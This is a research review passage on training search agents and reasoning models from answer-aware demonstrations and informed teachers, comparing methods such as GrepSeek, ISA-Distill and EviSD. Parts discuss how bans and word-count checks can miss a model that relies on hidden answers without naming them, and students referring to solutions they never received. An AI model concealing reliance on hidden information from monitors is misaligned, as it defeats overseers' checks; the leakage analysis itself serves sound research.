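The higher trajectory score may also have a simpler explanation. If the reasoning states the answer early, a model without the answer can read it there, and its uncertainty falls too. A ban delays such statements, so the blind model stays uncertain for longer and the gap stays wide. The score could then rise even if the writer relied on the answer no more than before.

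### Measuring the search terms

The pipeline of Salemi and colleagues relies on similar bans in target masking and in the rules for editing the reasoning. The prompt for writing commands also tells the Tutor to check explicitly that it hasn't used a forbidden term. If Peng and colleagues are right about monitoring, this instruction comes close to telling the Tutor to do it.

Their numbers still can't be applied directly to search data. They come from long explanations of open-ended responses, whereas a command contains only a few search terms. A ban can also have a larger effect in a command, because removing "Delhi" from a search changes the results. The safer lesson is that the absence of forbidden words doesn't show that the answer had no influence. If the writer doesn't need a piece of information, it is better to remove it from the context than to forbid its use.

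The same comparison could be run on search terms. The following test is a proposal. For each command, a model calculates the probability of the search terms $c_k$ twice, once from the question and earlier turns $h_k$ alone, and once with extra information $z$:

$$G_k = \log_2 p(c_k \mid h_k, z) - \log_2 p(c_k \mid h_k)$$

Suppose the model gives a first search for "Oberoi Group" a probability of 2% without the extra information and 60% with it. The gain is $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits. A search for "Oberoi family" and "hotel" might go from 30% to 33%, a gain of only 0.14 bits. Unlike the drop in entropy, this gain registers a switch from one confident prediction to another. If the model's predictions matched the data both with and without $z$, the average gain would equal the mutual information between the action and the answer, which is the part of the loss that a student can't remove.

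Several details would matter in practice:

- The extra information should include the evidence as well as the answer. "Delhi" alone may not help a model predict "Oberoi Group", but the passage about the head office would.
- The calculation should leave out the reasoning from the same turn. If that reasoning already names the company, the search becomes easy to predict either way and the leak disappears from the score.
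- It should cover only the search terms, because fixed parts of the command, such as the name of the corpus file, would dilute the result.
- The best model for the calculation is probably the student before training, since the aim is to find searches that it couldn't have predicted.

A positive gain wouldn't prove a leak, because a sensible search can also become more likely once the answer is known. The Planner's discarded commands would be a convenient baseline, because the Planner had the same history but not the answer. A builder could flag any Tutor command whose gain exceeds that of, say, 95% of the Planner's commands for the same hop.

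To test the effect of the ban, the Tutor could write commands for the same few hundred questions with and without it. The comparison should leave out the target's own names, since the ban will lower the score almost automatically by removing them. If the remaining terms depended more on the answer under the ban, Peng and colleagues' finding would extend to search. Sun and colleagues use a related calculation to study feedback on an agent's own searches, but here it would be used only to choose which demonstrations to keep.

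## What agents learn from answer-aware demonstrations

An audit can show that the answer influenced a demonstration, but not that a student learns less from it. To test this, a researcher would ideally train two students on the same questions, one on answer-aware demonstrations and one on blind ones. Few of the experiments below come close to that design, and most of those that do involve written reasoning.

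### Students of written reasoning

To test the effect on students, Peng and colleagues used a larger writer model than in their anchoring tests to generate reasoning for 100,000 LMArena questions. They then fine-tuned four student models on the results, once for each way of instructing the writer.

The most striking result is on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 70.0% before this training and 33.3% after learning from reasoning written under the neutral prompt. The table also covers a larger student and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

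| Reasoning used for training | AIME, 8B | AIME, 32B | GPQA, 8B | GPQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 58.1 | 64.1 |
| Neutral prompt | 33.3 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 60.6 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 33.3 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 61.1 |
| Outline first | 40.0 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 62.7 |
| Outline first, from a writer fine-tuned to do so | 44.2 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 65.2 |

The drop on AIME is weaker evidence that answer-aware reasoning teaches harmful habits than Peng and colleagues suggest, because this experiment has no student trained on blind reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the training questions were general chat with little comparable mathematics. Training on them might have damaged the model's mathematics even if the writer of the reasoning had never seen a response.

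The length of the reasoning may matter too. The samples that Peng and colleagues used to measure anchoring averaged under 400 tokens, whereas reasoning models often write thousands on a competition problem. If the training examples were similarly short, the student may just have learned to stop thinking too early, which it would also have learned from equally short answer-blind reasoning.

Comparisons among the trained students are more reliable, because those students learned from the same kind of questions and responses. Outlining first helped the smaller student on both tests and the larger one on GPQA. But the smaller student's 6.7-point gain on AIME is only two problems out of 30, so it is better evidence that outlining helps than of how much it helps.

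### The comparison with blind reasoning

A smaller experiment in the same paper does include blind reasoning. It uses 16,000 examples and ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a judge model scores responses to difficult user requests. Peng and colleagues ran it twice, with a different model as teacher and judge each time.

| Source of the reasoning | First teacher | Second teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, one attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
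| Blind, best of three attempts | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Answer visible, neutral prompt | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Answer visible, told to hide it | 45.5 | 36.9 |
| Answer visible, outline first | 48.2 | 39.6 |

Ordinary answer-aware reasoning did slightly worse than blind reasoning, by 1.2 points with the first teacher and 2.4 with the second. Outlining first added 4.2 points with both teachers, enough to overtake blind reasoning. So how the writer used the answer mattered more than whether it had the answer. The lead over blind data is small, though, and falls to 1.5 and 0.4 points if the blind teacher also makes three attempts and keeps the best.

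These results partly conflict with the theory that training data is better when it depends less on the answer. Blind reasoning can't depend on an answer its writer never saw, yet it came second to outlining. This may be because the answer-aware examples end in better responses, which had gone through several rounds of refinement, while a blind attempt presumably ends in whatever the teacher came up with. Some of the benefit may come from the response rather than the reasoning before it. A search agent would gain much less from better responses, since its final answer is often just a name such as "Delhi".

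In the main experiment, the ban with a threat slightly raised all four students' scores on ArenaHard compared with the neutral prompt. But it lowered all four on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and facts over a conversation. The largest drop was from 38.2 to 33.0. Searching also depends on keeping track of earlier turns, so a builder who relies on bans should probably check for a similar loss.

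### Reasoning added to recorded actions

Records of successful agents often contain actions but no reasoning, because many companies hide their models' reasoning. In *CoT-Factory*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write the missing reasoning. At each step, this model receives the history and the agent's next action, but not the result of that action. A larger model then checks whether the reasoning could lead to the action and whether each problem and plan it mentions fits the history.

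The writer is given the action it has to justify, so its reasoning at each step is post-hoc rationalization. It can leak less information than a Tutor because it doesn't receive the final answer.

To measure how much this reconstruction loses, Zhu and colleagues used recordings that still had their original reasoning and withheld it from the writer. Their main test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 18.35% before training, 28.46% after training on the original reasoning, 26.96% after training on the reconstructed reasoning, and 3.33% after training on the actions alone.

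Across the eight scores that Zhu and colleagues report on six benchmarks, the reconstructed reasoning recovered an average of 68% of the gain from the original reasoning for this student, and 64% for a student with 9 billion parameters. These averages count any loss as zero, but the reconstructed reasoning made both students worse on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions often require looking things up. The smaller student fell from 44.85% to 43.03% and the larger one from 49.30% to 45.42%, while the original reasoning improved both. Counting the losses as negative lowers the average recovery to about 61% and 52%.

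Zhu and colleagues found that the students sometimes failed to submit a final answer on GAIA. This seems more like a problem with the format than with the search. But GAIA is the benchmark in the set that most resembles a search agent's work, so the failures are worth checking before using this kind of data for search.

Three other ways of reconstructing the reasoning left the smaller student below its starting score on every benchmark. One rewards the writer for reasoning that makes the known action more predictable, and another uses the same measure to choose among candidates. Zhu and colleagues give examples where the reasoning that best predicts the action contains arithmetic errors or mistakes about the history. Data made with access to the target varied widely in quality, as it did on ArenaHard.

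Their smaller experiments, on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, suggest two lessons for builders:

- **How to check the reasoning.** Asking a model for an overall judgment of each piece of reasoning didn't help, as the student scored 30.6% with this check and 31.3% without it. Extracting the individual problems and plans and checking each against the history raised the score to 37.3%.
- **How varied to make it.** When the writer sampled with little randomness, the student scored 31.3%. With more randomness, it scored 38.0%, although nearly every step passed the checks in both cases. Two datasets that look equally clean in an audit can therefore produce quite different students.

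The results also support removing the Tutor's preview of search results, since CoT-Factory's writer never sees the result of an action and its reasoning still makes useful training data. But the results don't show that answer-aware commands are harmless, because CoT-Factory keeps an agent's original actions.

### A teacher with notes on the solution

Another method, from *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), trains the teacher and student together and uses one model for both roles. The student receives only the task, while the teacher also receives the actions a stronger model took to solve it, or a summary of them, but not a gold answer.

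The teacher attempts the task many times. Its training objective is

$$J_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, I)}[R(o)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the task and history, $I$ the notes, $o$ an attempt and $R$ its reward. The second term penalizes the teacher for behaving in ways that the same model would find unlikely without the notes. This pushes it towards solutions that the student could plausibly produce. The student then learns from the teacher's attempts, and failed attempts make the behavior in them less likely. The builder can train either role alone or both at once.

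Training with privileged information can help an agent that won't have it later. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 23.6% before training and 27.5% after ordinary RL. It scored 32.3% after SFT on the stronger model's actions and reasoning, followed by RL. The three versions of the new method scored between 40.7% and 44.1%, close to the stronger model's 45.0%.

Penaloza and colleagues also looked for leakage by measuring the share of attempts that contained words such as "hint", "secret" or "privileged information". The share rose in the teacher's attempts during training, but it didn't rise meaningfully in the student's attempts at test time over 300 training steps. This is encouraging, because the student had learned from attempts that increasingly contained those words.

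However, the count would miss a student that acts as though it had notes but never mentions them. For example, if an agent searched for "The Oberoi Group" before any result had named the company, none of these words would appear.

Two other findings are more relevant to the imitation gap. Penaloza and colleagues measured how much the notes changed the model's behavior before training, and larger changes generally went with worse final results. On customer-service tasks, when they trained only the student, the best notes listed which tools the stronger model had used but not what it had entered into them. This fits the averaging argument, since a teacher that relies less on hidden information is easier to copy. But the notes differed in several ways at once, and the researchers describe this analysis as observational.

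Penaloza and colleagues also tried a simpler procedure that is closer to ordinary SFT on answer-aware demonstrations. They first trained a teacher to use its notes, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's successful attempts. On the customer-service tasks, this student did better than one trained on the stronger model's actions alone, but worse than one trained on the stronger model's actions and reasoning. When the student could also learn from failed attempts, it did better than both. They conclude that the successful attempts alone gave the student too little negative feedback. The Tutor's demonstrations may have the same weakness, because they leave out the commands that failed.

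Finally, they took agents trained on customer service tasks and tested them on seven sets of search questions, including HotpotQA. With Qwen3-8B, all three versions of the method did better than the untrained model, and two also beat SFT followed by RL. Learning from a privileged teacher therefore didn't damage the model's general ability to search. But none of the training tasks were search questions, so this test can't show what happens when the teacher's searches depend on the answer.

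### What a search agent gained from the demonstrations

Salemi and colleagues also trained their search agent, GrepSeek, with one stage left out or with fewer demonstrations from the Tutor and Planner. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks for the 9-billion-parameter version.

| Demonstrations for SFT | RL afterwards? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.3235 |
| 10,000 | No | 0.3803 |
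| 2,000 | Yes | 0.4690 |
| 5,000 | Yes | 0.4911 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 0.5226 |

Both stages matter. The first 2,000 demonstrations provided about 73% of SFT's total benefit, and the other 8,000 added more than five points on a 100-point scale. An agent can probably learn the format of a command, and how to limit its output, from fairly few examples. The demonstrations also help by keeping RL from collapsing.

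These results show that the data are useful, but they don't show whether the blind Planner is the reason. The ablations in the paper's main text vary the training stage, the number of demonstrations and the model size, but the demonstrations always come from the Tutor and Planner together. If the Tutor had written all of the reasoning itself, the agent might have scored about the same. To test this, a builder would need to generate demonstrations for the same questions with and without the Planner, then train otherwise identical agents on each set.

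A second experiment could replace the pipeline with blind attempts, again using the same shell commands and the same RL. One of the paper's baselines is partly similar: it uses rejection sampling, in which an agent learns from attempts that reached the right answer, but with an ordinary search engine instead of shell commands. This agent averaged between 0.4389 and 0.4613, depending on the search engine, compared with 0.3803 for GrepSeek after SFT alone.

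This gap could come from the search tool rather than the answer-aware demonstrations, because exact-string commands are harder to use than a search engine that ranks passages by relevance. Search-o1, an agent with no additional training, already averaged at least 0.4165 with the same search engines. After RL, GrepSeek scored 0.5226, compared with 0.4945 for the best agent trained by RL with a search engine. With models of 4 billion parameters, the scores were 0.4280 and 0.3946. None of these comparisons changes only the generator's access to the answer.

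The EviPath comparison on HotpotQA comes closer, because answer-aware data from a small model beat the same model's blind data. A small model working blind probably fails many of the harder questions, so some of the advantage may come from covering more questions. The advantage might shrink or disappear with a stronger generator.

### Which habits remain after RL

GrepSeek's training statistics give some idea of what RL changes. Most of the commands' structure stayed about the same after SFT. The agent continued to search for exact strings, pass the results through further filters, and limit how much text came back. Other habits did change:

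- The average number of commands per question fell from 3.06 to 2.56.
- The usual limit on returned text rose from roughly five lines to ten.
- The agent used about 50% more tokens for reasoning.

RL can therefore change how an agent searches without changing the format of its commands. This is unsurprising, since changing a sensible format would rarely improve the agent's score.

The drop in commands is harder to interpret. Salemi and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to combine more steps into each command. But their statistics show little change in the number of filters, so the larger amount of text per search seems a better explanation. The agent may also have dropped pointless searches, such as the extra one about the two Scottish castles in a sample demonstration. Or it may have stopped checking its answers, which would be a problem. The average can't distinguish between these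 explanations, so someone would have to read the trajectories or classify the searches.

RL may also do little about names that appear too early. If the agent remembers The Oberoi Group, searching for it at once earns the same reward as looking up the family first. Looking up the family first earns more only when the family is obscure, because a guess will then usually fail.

RL therefore discourages guessing more strongly when guesses fail more often during training. GrepSeek's underlying model, answering from memory without searching, had an average $F_1$ score of 0.28 on HotpotQA, one of the two datasets used for RL. Guesses would fail more often on questions the model can't answer from memory, so RL should discourage some guessing. A builder could strengthen this effect by choosing such questions for training.

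There is some evidence that GrepSeek can run more searches than its demonstrations contain. The pipeline's outline limits demonstrations to three searches, but the agent averaged slightly more than three after SFT and 6.9 on BrowseComp-Plus after RL.

On BrowseComp-Plus, however, the agent trained without SFT did better by nearly six points. The benchmark has 830 questions, so chance in which questions were included is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although another training run could give a different result. Short, always successful demonstrations may have made the agent worse at long searches. RL would then have had little opportunity to correct this, because its training questions usually need only one or two steps.

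A more ordinary explanation may be that the agent has more memory on BrowseComp-Plus, where it can hold about 131,000 tokens, eight times as many as on the other benchmarks. The broad commands of an agent without SFT cause trouble when memory is limited, but with more memory, reading more text may help. Testing both agents with the same limit on returned text would help separate the two explanations.

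## Using the answer to grade an agent's own searches

A known answer can distort a search agent even when the agent never copies a demonstration. In on-policy distillation, the agent writes the whole attempt itself, but a teacher that has the answer or the evidence may give a low score to a search the agent needs.

### Scoring one search

Suppose the student has read the Oberoi question and searches for "Oberoi family" and "hotel". The teacher reads the same text, but its context also says that the family's company is The Oberoi Group. As Robert and Qader explain, a teacher of this kind writes nothing itself. It only calculates how likely each possible next token is after the student's text so far. If each search were a single token, the probabilities might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

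| First search | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The family and hotels | 50% | 10% |
| The Oberoi Group and its head office | 10% | 70% |
| Anything else | 40% | 20% |

The teacher's numbers make sense for a model that already has the company's name. They are bad advice for one that doesn't.

How much harm this does depends on the training method. The most direct method, imitation, moves all of the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Here it would make the student less likely to do the look-up and more likely to search for The Oberoi Group, even though the student never wrote that name. A student can therefore learn from feedback alone to name entities too early. The mutual-information bound also applies here.

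Yang and colleagues designed a more cautious method, RLSD, which uses the teacher's probability only for the tokens that the student wrote. RL gives each attempt an advantage $A$, positive if the attempt scored above the average for its question and negative if it scored below. In RLSD, the sign of $A$ determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher only changes the size of the update. RLSD doesn't directly change the probability of the name "The Oberoi Group" unless the student writes it.

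Two later methods, EviSD and ISA-Distill, also work this way and let the teacher change the update by at most 20%. If $A = 1$, a token's credit stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so a useful search in a successful attempt always becomes more likely.

This limit preserves the direction of each update, but not necessarily the direction of their sum. Suppose a search appears equally often in attempts with $A = 1$ and attempts with $A = -1$. Ordinary RL would leave its probability about the same. If the teacher always lowered the search's credit as far as the limit allows, the credits would become 0.8 and −1.2, for an average of −0.2. Training would then favor the search only if more than 60% of the attempts containing it succeeded, instead of 50%. A small but consistent bias in the teacher can therefore make a useful search less common.

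### How often useful searches get lower scores

Sun and colleagues tested this on 698 searches that an agent made for 228 HotpotQA training questions. For each search, they chose a relevant fact that the search results supported. They calculated the teacher's average log-probability for the search tokens with and without that fact in its context. The teacher and student were the same 3-billion-parameter model.

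They also measured whether each search had helped the student. The student finished the question 16 times with the real search results and 16 times with the passages supporting the fact blanked out. A search counted as useful if the student answered correctly more often with the passages than without them.

By this measure, 396 of the searches were useful. Adding the fact lowered the teacher's score for 251 of them, or 63.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56.9% to 69.9%. Sun and colleagues also ran three stricter checks:

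| Check | Useful searches | Lower teacher score | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the fact with nothing | 396 | 251 | 63.4% (56.9–69.9) |
| Compare it with unrelated text of the same length | 396 | 258 | 65.2% (58.8–71.3) |
| Require a minimum drop in both comparisons, with two wordings of the fact | 396 | 171 | 43.2% (37.2–49.2) |
| Count only searches that helped in both halves of the 16 runs | 293 | 183 | 62.5% (54.7–70.0) |

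The second check shows that the longer context alone doesn't explain the drop. The minimum drop in the third check is only 0.01 nats per token, which makes a ten-token search about 10% less likely. Fewer than half of the useful searches met that minimum consistently, which suggests that many of the drops are small or depend on wording.

The score also covers both the tag that opens a search and the words of the query. Knowing the company might make the teacher less likely to search, but better at predicting the query once a search has begun. These effects could partly cancel, so scoring the opening tag separately would show more clearly whether the teacher undervalues searching.

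These numbers come from one small model and one dataset, and they measure the feedback, not its effect on a student. They do show that an informed teacher often gives less credit to searches that demonstrably helped.

### Estimating what the student can recall

A low score is fair if the student already remembers the company. The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose, ISA-Distill, therefore estimates whether the student can recall a fact and scores the search for it accordingly.

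For each search, a selector uses the gold answer and evidence to choose a relevant fact, then writes a question about it, such as "Which hotel company is the Oberoi family part of?" The student answers it 32 times without searching. The method averages the student's confidence over these answers, then uses a curve that Sun and colleagues fitted before training to convert the average into $k$, the estimated probability that the student is right.

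The teacher then scores the student's search in two ways. In the fact-use view, the teacher receives the fact and an instruction to use it. In the evidence-seeking view, it receives only the question about the fact and an instruction to look for evidence. For a search token $x$, let $q_0(x)$ be its probability without either addition, and $q_K(x)$ and $q_S(x)$ its probabilities in the two views. ISA-Distill compares each view with the original:

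$$z^K = \tanh\left(\tau \ln \frac{q_K(x)}{q_0(x)}\right), \qquad z^S = \tanh\left(\tau \ln \frac{q_S(x)}{q_0(x)}\right)$$

It then weights the two results by $k$ and adjusts the token's credit:

$$c = k z^K + (1-k) z^S, \qquad \hat{A} = A + \lambda |A| c$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps each comparison between −1 and 1. Sun and colleagues set $\tau = 5$, which makes the comparison quite sensitive, and $\lambda = 0.2$, which gives the 20% limit.

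Suppose a token in the family look-up has a probability of 40% originally, 30% in the fact-use view and 50% in the evidence-seeking view. Then $z^K$ is about −0.89 and $z^S$ about 0.81. The credit now depends on what the student can recall:

| | Student probably doesn't know the company ($k = 0.1$) | Student probably knows it ($k = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined feedback $c$ | 0.64 | −0.72 |
| Credit in a successful attempt ($A = 1$) | 1.13 | 0.86 |
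| Credit in a failed attempt ($A = -1$) | −0.87 | −1.14 |

The same search gets extra credit when the student needs it and less credit when the student doesn't. With these numbers, the feedback changes sign when $k$ is about 0.47.

A weakness of this method is that $k$ measures confidence rather than correctness. A student that consistently names the wrong company gets a high $k$, and the method then discourages the search that would correct it. The fitted curve accounts for this only on average. Since the builder already has the correct fact during training, checking the 32 answers against it might be better, at least for short answers such as names.

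### What the weighting changed

Sun and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter agents with each kind of feedback and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. The accuracy figures below are exact-match scores, meaning the share of answers that match an accepted answer after minor normalization.

| Feedback | Average accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.1% | 1.53 |
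| Fact use only | 41.2% | 1.92 |
| Evidence seeking only | 43.3% | 2.97 |
| Fixed mix, 20% fact use and 80% evidence seeking | 41.3% | 2.13 |
| Weighted by recoverability (ISA-Distill) | 43.9% | 2.22 |

As one would expect, an agent learned to search less from a teacher that had the fact than from evidence-seeking feedback, and its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. But with evidence-seeking feedback, the agent learned to search nearly up to the limit of three searches per question. Without that limit, it might have run many more searches, and it's unclear whether they would have helped.

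ISA-Distill used about 25% fewer searches than evidence seeking alone. That reduction is a better argument for it than the 0.6-point gain in accuracy, which is small enough to be chance. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent of the same size with five random seeds, and its average score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The fixed mix's result is harder to explain. The mix gave most of the weight to evidence seeking, yet the agent behaved almost as if it had received only fact-use feedback. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights must suit each situation. In training, $k$ averaged 0.163, but many batches contained values both below 0.1 and above 0.9, and a fixed mix can't adjust to that variation. Their explanation may be right, but repeating the experiment with other seeds would make the case much stronger.

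The experiment also lacks an agent trained by RL alone in the same format. It therefore shows that fact-use feedback was worse than feedback that encouraged searching, but not whether it was worse than no teacher feedback.

With 7-billion-parameter models, ISA-Distill searched 7.2% less than EviSD on questions that usually need one passage and 2.9% more on questions that need several. One question asked where Brooklyn Sudano's mother died. Both agents' first search showed that her mother was Donna Summer and that the funeral was in Nashville, but not where she died. The ISA-Distill agent searched again and found that she died in Naples, Florida, while the EviSD agent stopped searching and made up a death in a Miami hospital. A single case proves little, but it shows the kind of search an informed teacher might fail to reward.

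### Evidence, hindsight or the answer alone

The table gives the average accuracy that Sun and colleagues reported for 7-billion-parameter agents. Search-R1 is trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, without a teacher. The other methods differ mainly in what their teacher sees.

| Method | What the teacher sees | Seven benchmarks | Without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | No teacher | 39.6% | 39.6% |
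| RLSD | The gold answer | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| EviSD | Evidence when it scores a search, the answer when it scores an answer | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| SD-Search | Queries and outcomes from several attempts | 47.6% | 46.5% |
| ISA-Distill | One fact, shown in one view and hidden in the other | 48.0% | 47.6% |

The last column is recalculated without Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The *EviSD* paper reports higher averages for two of these methods, 46.2% for RLSD and 50.8% for EviSD. Its scores match those from Sun and colleagues on the other six benchmarks, so the whole difference comes from Bamboogle. EviSD's Bamboogle score is 74.6% in the *EviSD* paper and 49.6% in Sun and colleagues' paper.

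With or without Bamboogle, RLSD with the answer beats Search-R1 but trails the other three methods. Feedback from a teacher that knows the answer can therefore help an agent and still be a poor choice. The gain may not come from the answer. GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same situation and has no informed teacher, does about as well as RLSD when Bamboogle is excluded. On the same six benchmarks, RLSD scored 2.1 points higher with general advice on how to search than with the answer for 7-billion-parameter agents, but 1.7 points lower for 3-billion-parameter ones.

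*EviSD* provides the cleanest comparison of the answer with evidence because it changed only the teacher's context. Average accuracy was 50.8% when the teacher had evidence for searches and 48.7% when it had only the answer. Accuracy was 50.6% when the teacher had both throughout, so the answer did little harm as long as the evidence was there too.

At first this seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, because the evidence contains the facts that make a search look redundant. But evidence also helps a teacher judge the wording of a query, which the answer "Delhi" alone hardly does. In one failed attempt, the student searched for "Reg Cattermole in the movie Rock and Chips", although the character comes from *Harry Potter*. The teacher's feedback reduced the penalty on "Reg" from −0.372 to −0.333 and increased the penalty on "Rock" to −0.446. Apparently, evidence can both improve queries and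 discourage necessary searches in the same training run, and in EviSD the benefit seems to be larger.

The evidence may not need to be exactly right. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, replacing all the supporting passages with related ones that didn't support the answer lowered accuracy only from 44.2% to 43.6%.

SD-Search shows its teacher the queries from five attempts at each question and whether each attempt succeeded, but no passages. The student then imitates the teacher's probabilities only for the words of its own queries, and this imitation has a very small weight relative to the RL reward. Ma and colleagues hide the passages and reasoning because these can reveal the answer, and a teacher that knows the answer tends to favor skipping the search. When they included this material, average accuracy fell by 3.0 points. This separate experiment agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding.

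Hiding the passages doesn't remove every leak. If a successful attempt includes a later search for "Oberoi Group", the teacher has that name in its input when it scores the first search of another attempt. The gold answer also determines which attempts are labeled successful. Randomizing these labels lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, more than the 1.4 points lost by removing them, so the teacher does use the labels.

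The trained SD-Search agent ran about as many searches as a comparable agent trained by RL alone, but its searches more often returned a passage containing the answer. This suggests that informed feedback can improve queries without making the agent search less.

Imitating a teacher that holds the answer went much worse when the imitation covered the whole response. In the EviSD experiments, an agent trained this way averaged 8.4% with 7 billion parameters and 0.0% with 3 billion, and the larger one searched less as its success fell. The answer can't be the only cause, because imitating a teacher with general advice failed just as badly (6.2% and 0.0%). *CEPO* (2026), which studies reasoning, found a similar but milder effect. Two imitation methods scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

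### Informed teachers in mathematics

Researchers have studied informed teachers most closely in mathematics, where the teacher usually has a worked solution. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five models that write long reasoning before they answer. All five got worse at competition problems. The most useful comparison gave one 1.7-billion-parameter student different teachers:

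| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Larger model without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model with the solution | 35.0% |
| The student's own model with the solution | 30.8% |

The two larger teachers differed only in whether they had the solution, and having it turned a gain into a loss. A teacher with only the final answer did less damage. Kaur and colleagues trace the harm partly to the informed teacher discouraging words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a model uses when it reconsiders its approach. The uninformed teacher encouraged these words. A model that has the solution has no reason to reconsider, which is much like the problem with searches.

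The effect also appears in the text a model writes when it knows the answer. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a model without the solution averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words expressing uncertainty per problem. With the full solution in its context, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 words expressing uncertainty. On-policy training with the solution-informed model as teacher lowered the model's score on AIME 2024 by about 40%. SFT on correct responses written with the solution lowered the score even more, from 54.8% to 20.2%, while SFT on correct responses written without it lowered the score only to 51.0%.

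The share of problems a teacher model solves is a poor guide to how well its students will do. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a model solutions or outlines, which raised the share of problems it could solve in eight attempts from 76.4% to between 95.9% and 99.4%. Students of these teachers scored between 56% and 63% on AIME 2025, below the 66% baseline, and sometimes referred to "the given solution" when they had not been given one.

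Other experiments suggest that a solution's content matters less than its effect on how much the student reasons. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that imitating an informed teacher shortened a student's reasoning and lowered its accuracy. Training the student to move away from the teacher lengthened its reasoning and raised its accuracy, even when the teacher had the solution to an unrelated problem. With unrelated solutions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from about 26% to 71.5%. But He and colleagues had switched off the model's thinking mode, and Kaur and colleagues measured 75.8% for the same model with it on. Much of the gain may therefore come from restoring reasoning the model could already do.

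The same setting can make an informed teacher look better than it is. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Li, Xue and colleagues paired students that had thinking off with teachers that had it on. With thinking on at test time, the students averaged 56.2% if the teacher had the solution and 55.4% if it didn't, so the solution contributed almost nothing. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) also found that such teachers improved 4- and 8-billion-parameter students whether or not the teachers had the solution.

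Models tuned to follow instructions, without long reasoning, fare somewhat better. Two gained 0.6 points each in experiments by Kaur and colleagues, though another, tested by Du and colleagues, lost accuracy. Kim and colleagues show rapid gains in chemistry, where the training covered a narrower range of tasks. Small differences in the mathematics results deserve caution because, as Robert and Qader point out, AIME scores can vary by as much as 15 points between random seeds.

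Search agents usually write less reasoning than these models, so the losses in mathematics may not fully carry over. Still, in the *EviSD* experiments, average accuracy fell from 50.8% to 43.7% when the teacher's scores affected the agent's reasoning as well as its searches and answers. A builder who uses an informed teacher should probably let it score only the queries and the final answer.

### Predicting success instead of comparing words

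A builder can also use the answer for feedback without asking what an informed model would have written. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the privileged information only to a value model, which predicts how much reward the student will eventually earn from its current position. RL then uses changes in this prediction to assign credit to individual steps.

For the Oberoi question, a value model might predict a 30% chance of success before the student looks up the family and 70% once the company's name appears in the result. The look-up would get credit for the increase. The value model also has access to the company's name, but the search is still useful because the prediction is about a student that has to find it.

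*Le Critique* argues that a perfectly fitted value model leaves the RL gradient unbiased, whereas imitating an informed teacher changes the student's training target. A real value model will make errors, and it may have few similar attempts to learn from on rare entities. Unlike a distillation teacher, it also can't use information that depends on later steps, such as a critique of the finished attempt.

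## Testing whether a trained agent's search has been distorted

A builder can test for distortion by training several copies of one model on demonstrations that differ only in the information given to their generator. Salemi and colleagues didn't run this comparison for GrepSeek, but it would take fairly little compute, at least for SFT. Li and colleagues trained the OpenResearcher student in about eight hours on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, training on five sets of demonstrations with three random seeds each would take about 960 GPU-hours, not counting the compute needed to generate the data.

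### Five sets of demonstrations

| Set | What the generator knows | Which trajectories the builder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | The question and the results so far | Those with a correct answer |
| Answer-visible | Also the gold answer and supporting passages | Those with a correct answer |
| Answer-visible with a ban | The same, plus an instruction not to name the answer | Those with a correct answer |
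| Tutor and Planner | The Tutor knows the answer, the Planner doesn't | Those with a correct answer that pass the judge |
| Tutor and Planner, no judge | The same | Those with a correct answer, whatever the judge's verdict |

Everything else stays the same: the base model, the generator model, the questions, the number of trajectories, the token budget and the search tool. The search tool can make a large difference. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), replacing a keyword search engine with a neural one raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and lowered its average number of searches from 23.2 to 21.7.

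The five sets should also cover the same questions, because filtering blind attempts favors easy ones. A builder might start with equal numbers of easy questions, which the blind generator solves half the time, and hard ones, which it solves 5% of the time. After five attempts at each question, the blind set would be about 81% easy, compared with about half for an answer-visible generator that succeeds on nearly everything. The blind generator's student might then give up sooner on hard questions just because it saw fewer of them. To prevent this, the builder keeps a question only if every generator produced an acceptable trajectory for it, and uses one trajectory per question.

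The drawback is that the remaining questions are mostly ones a blind generator can solve, where answer access probably does the least harm. Making many more blind attempts at the hard questions would help, and so might training an extra pair of students on those questions alone.

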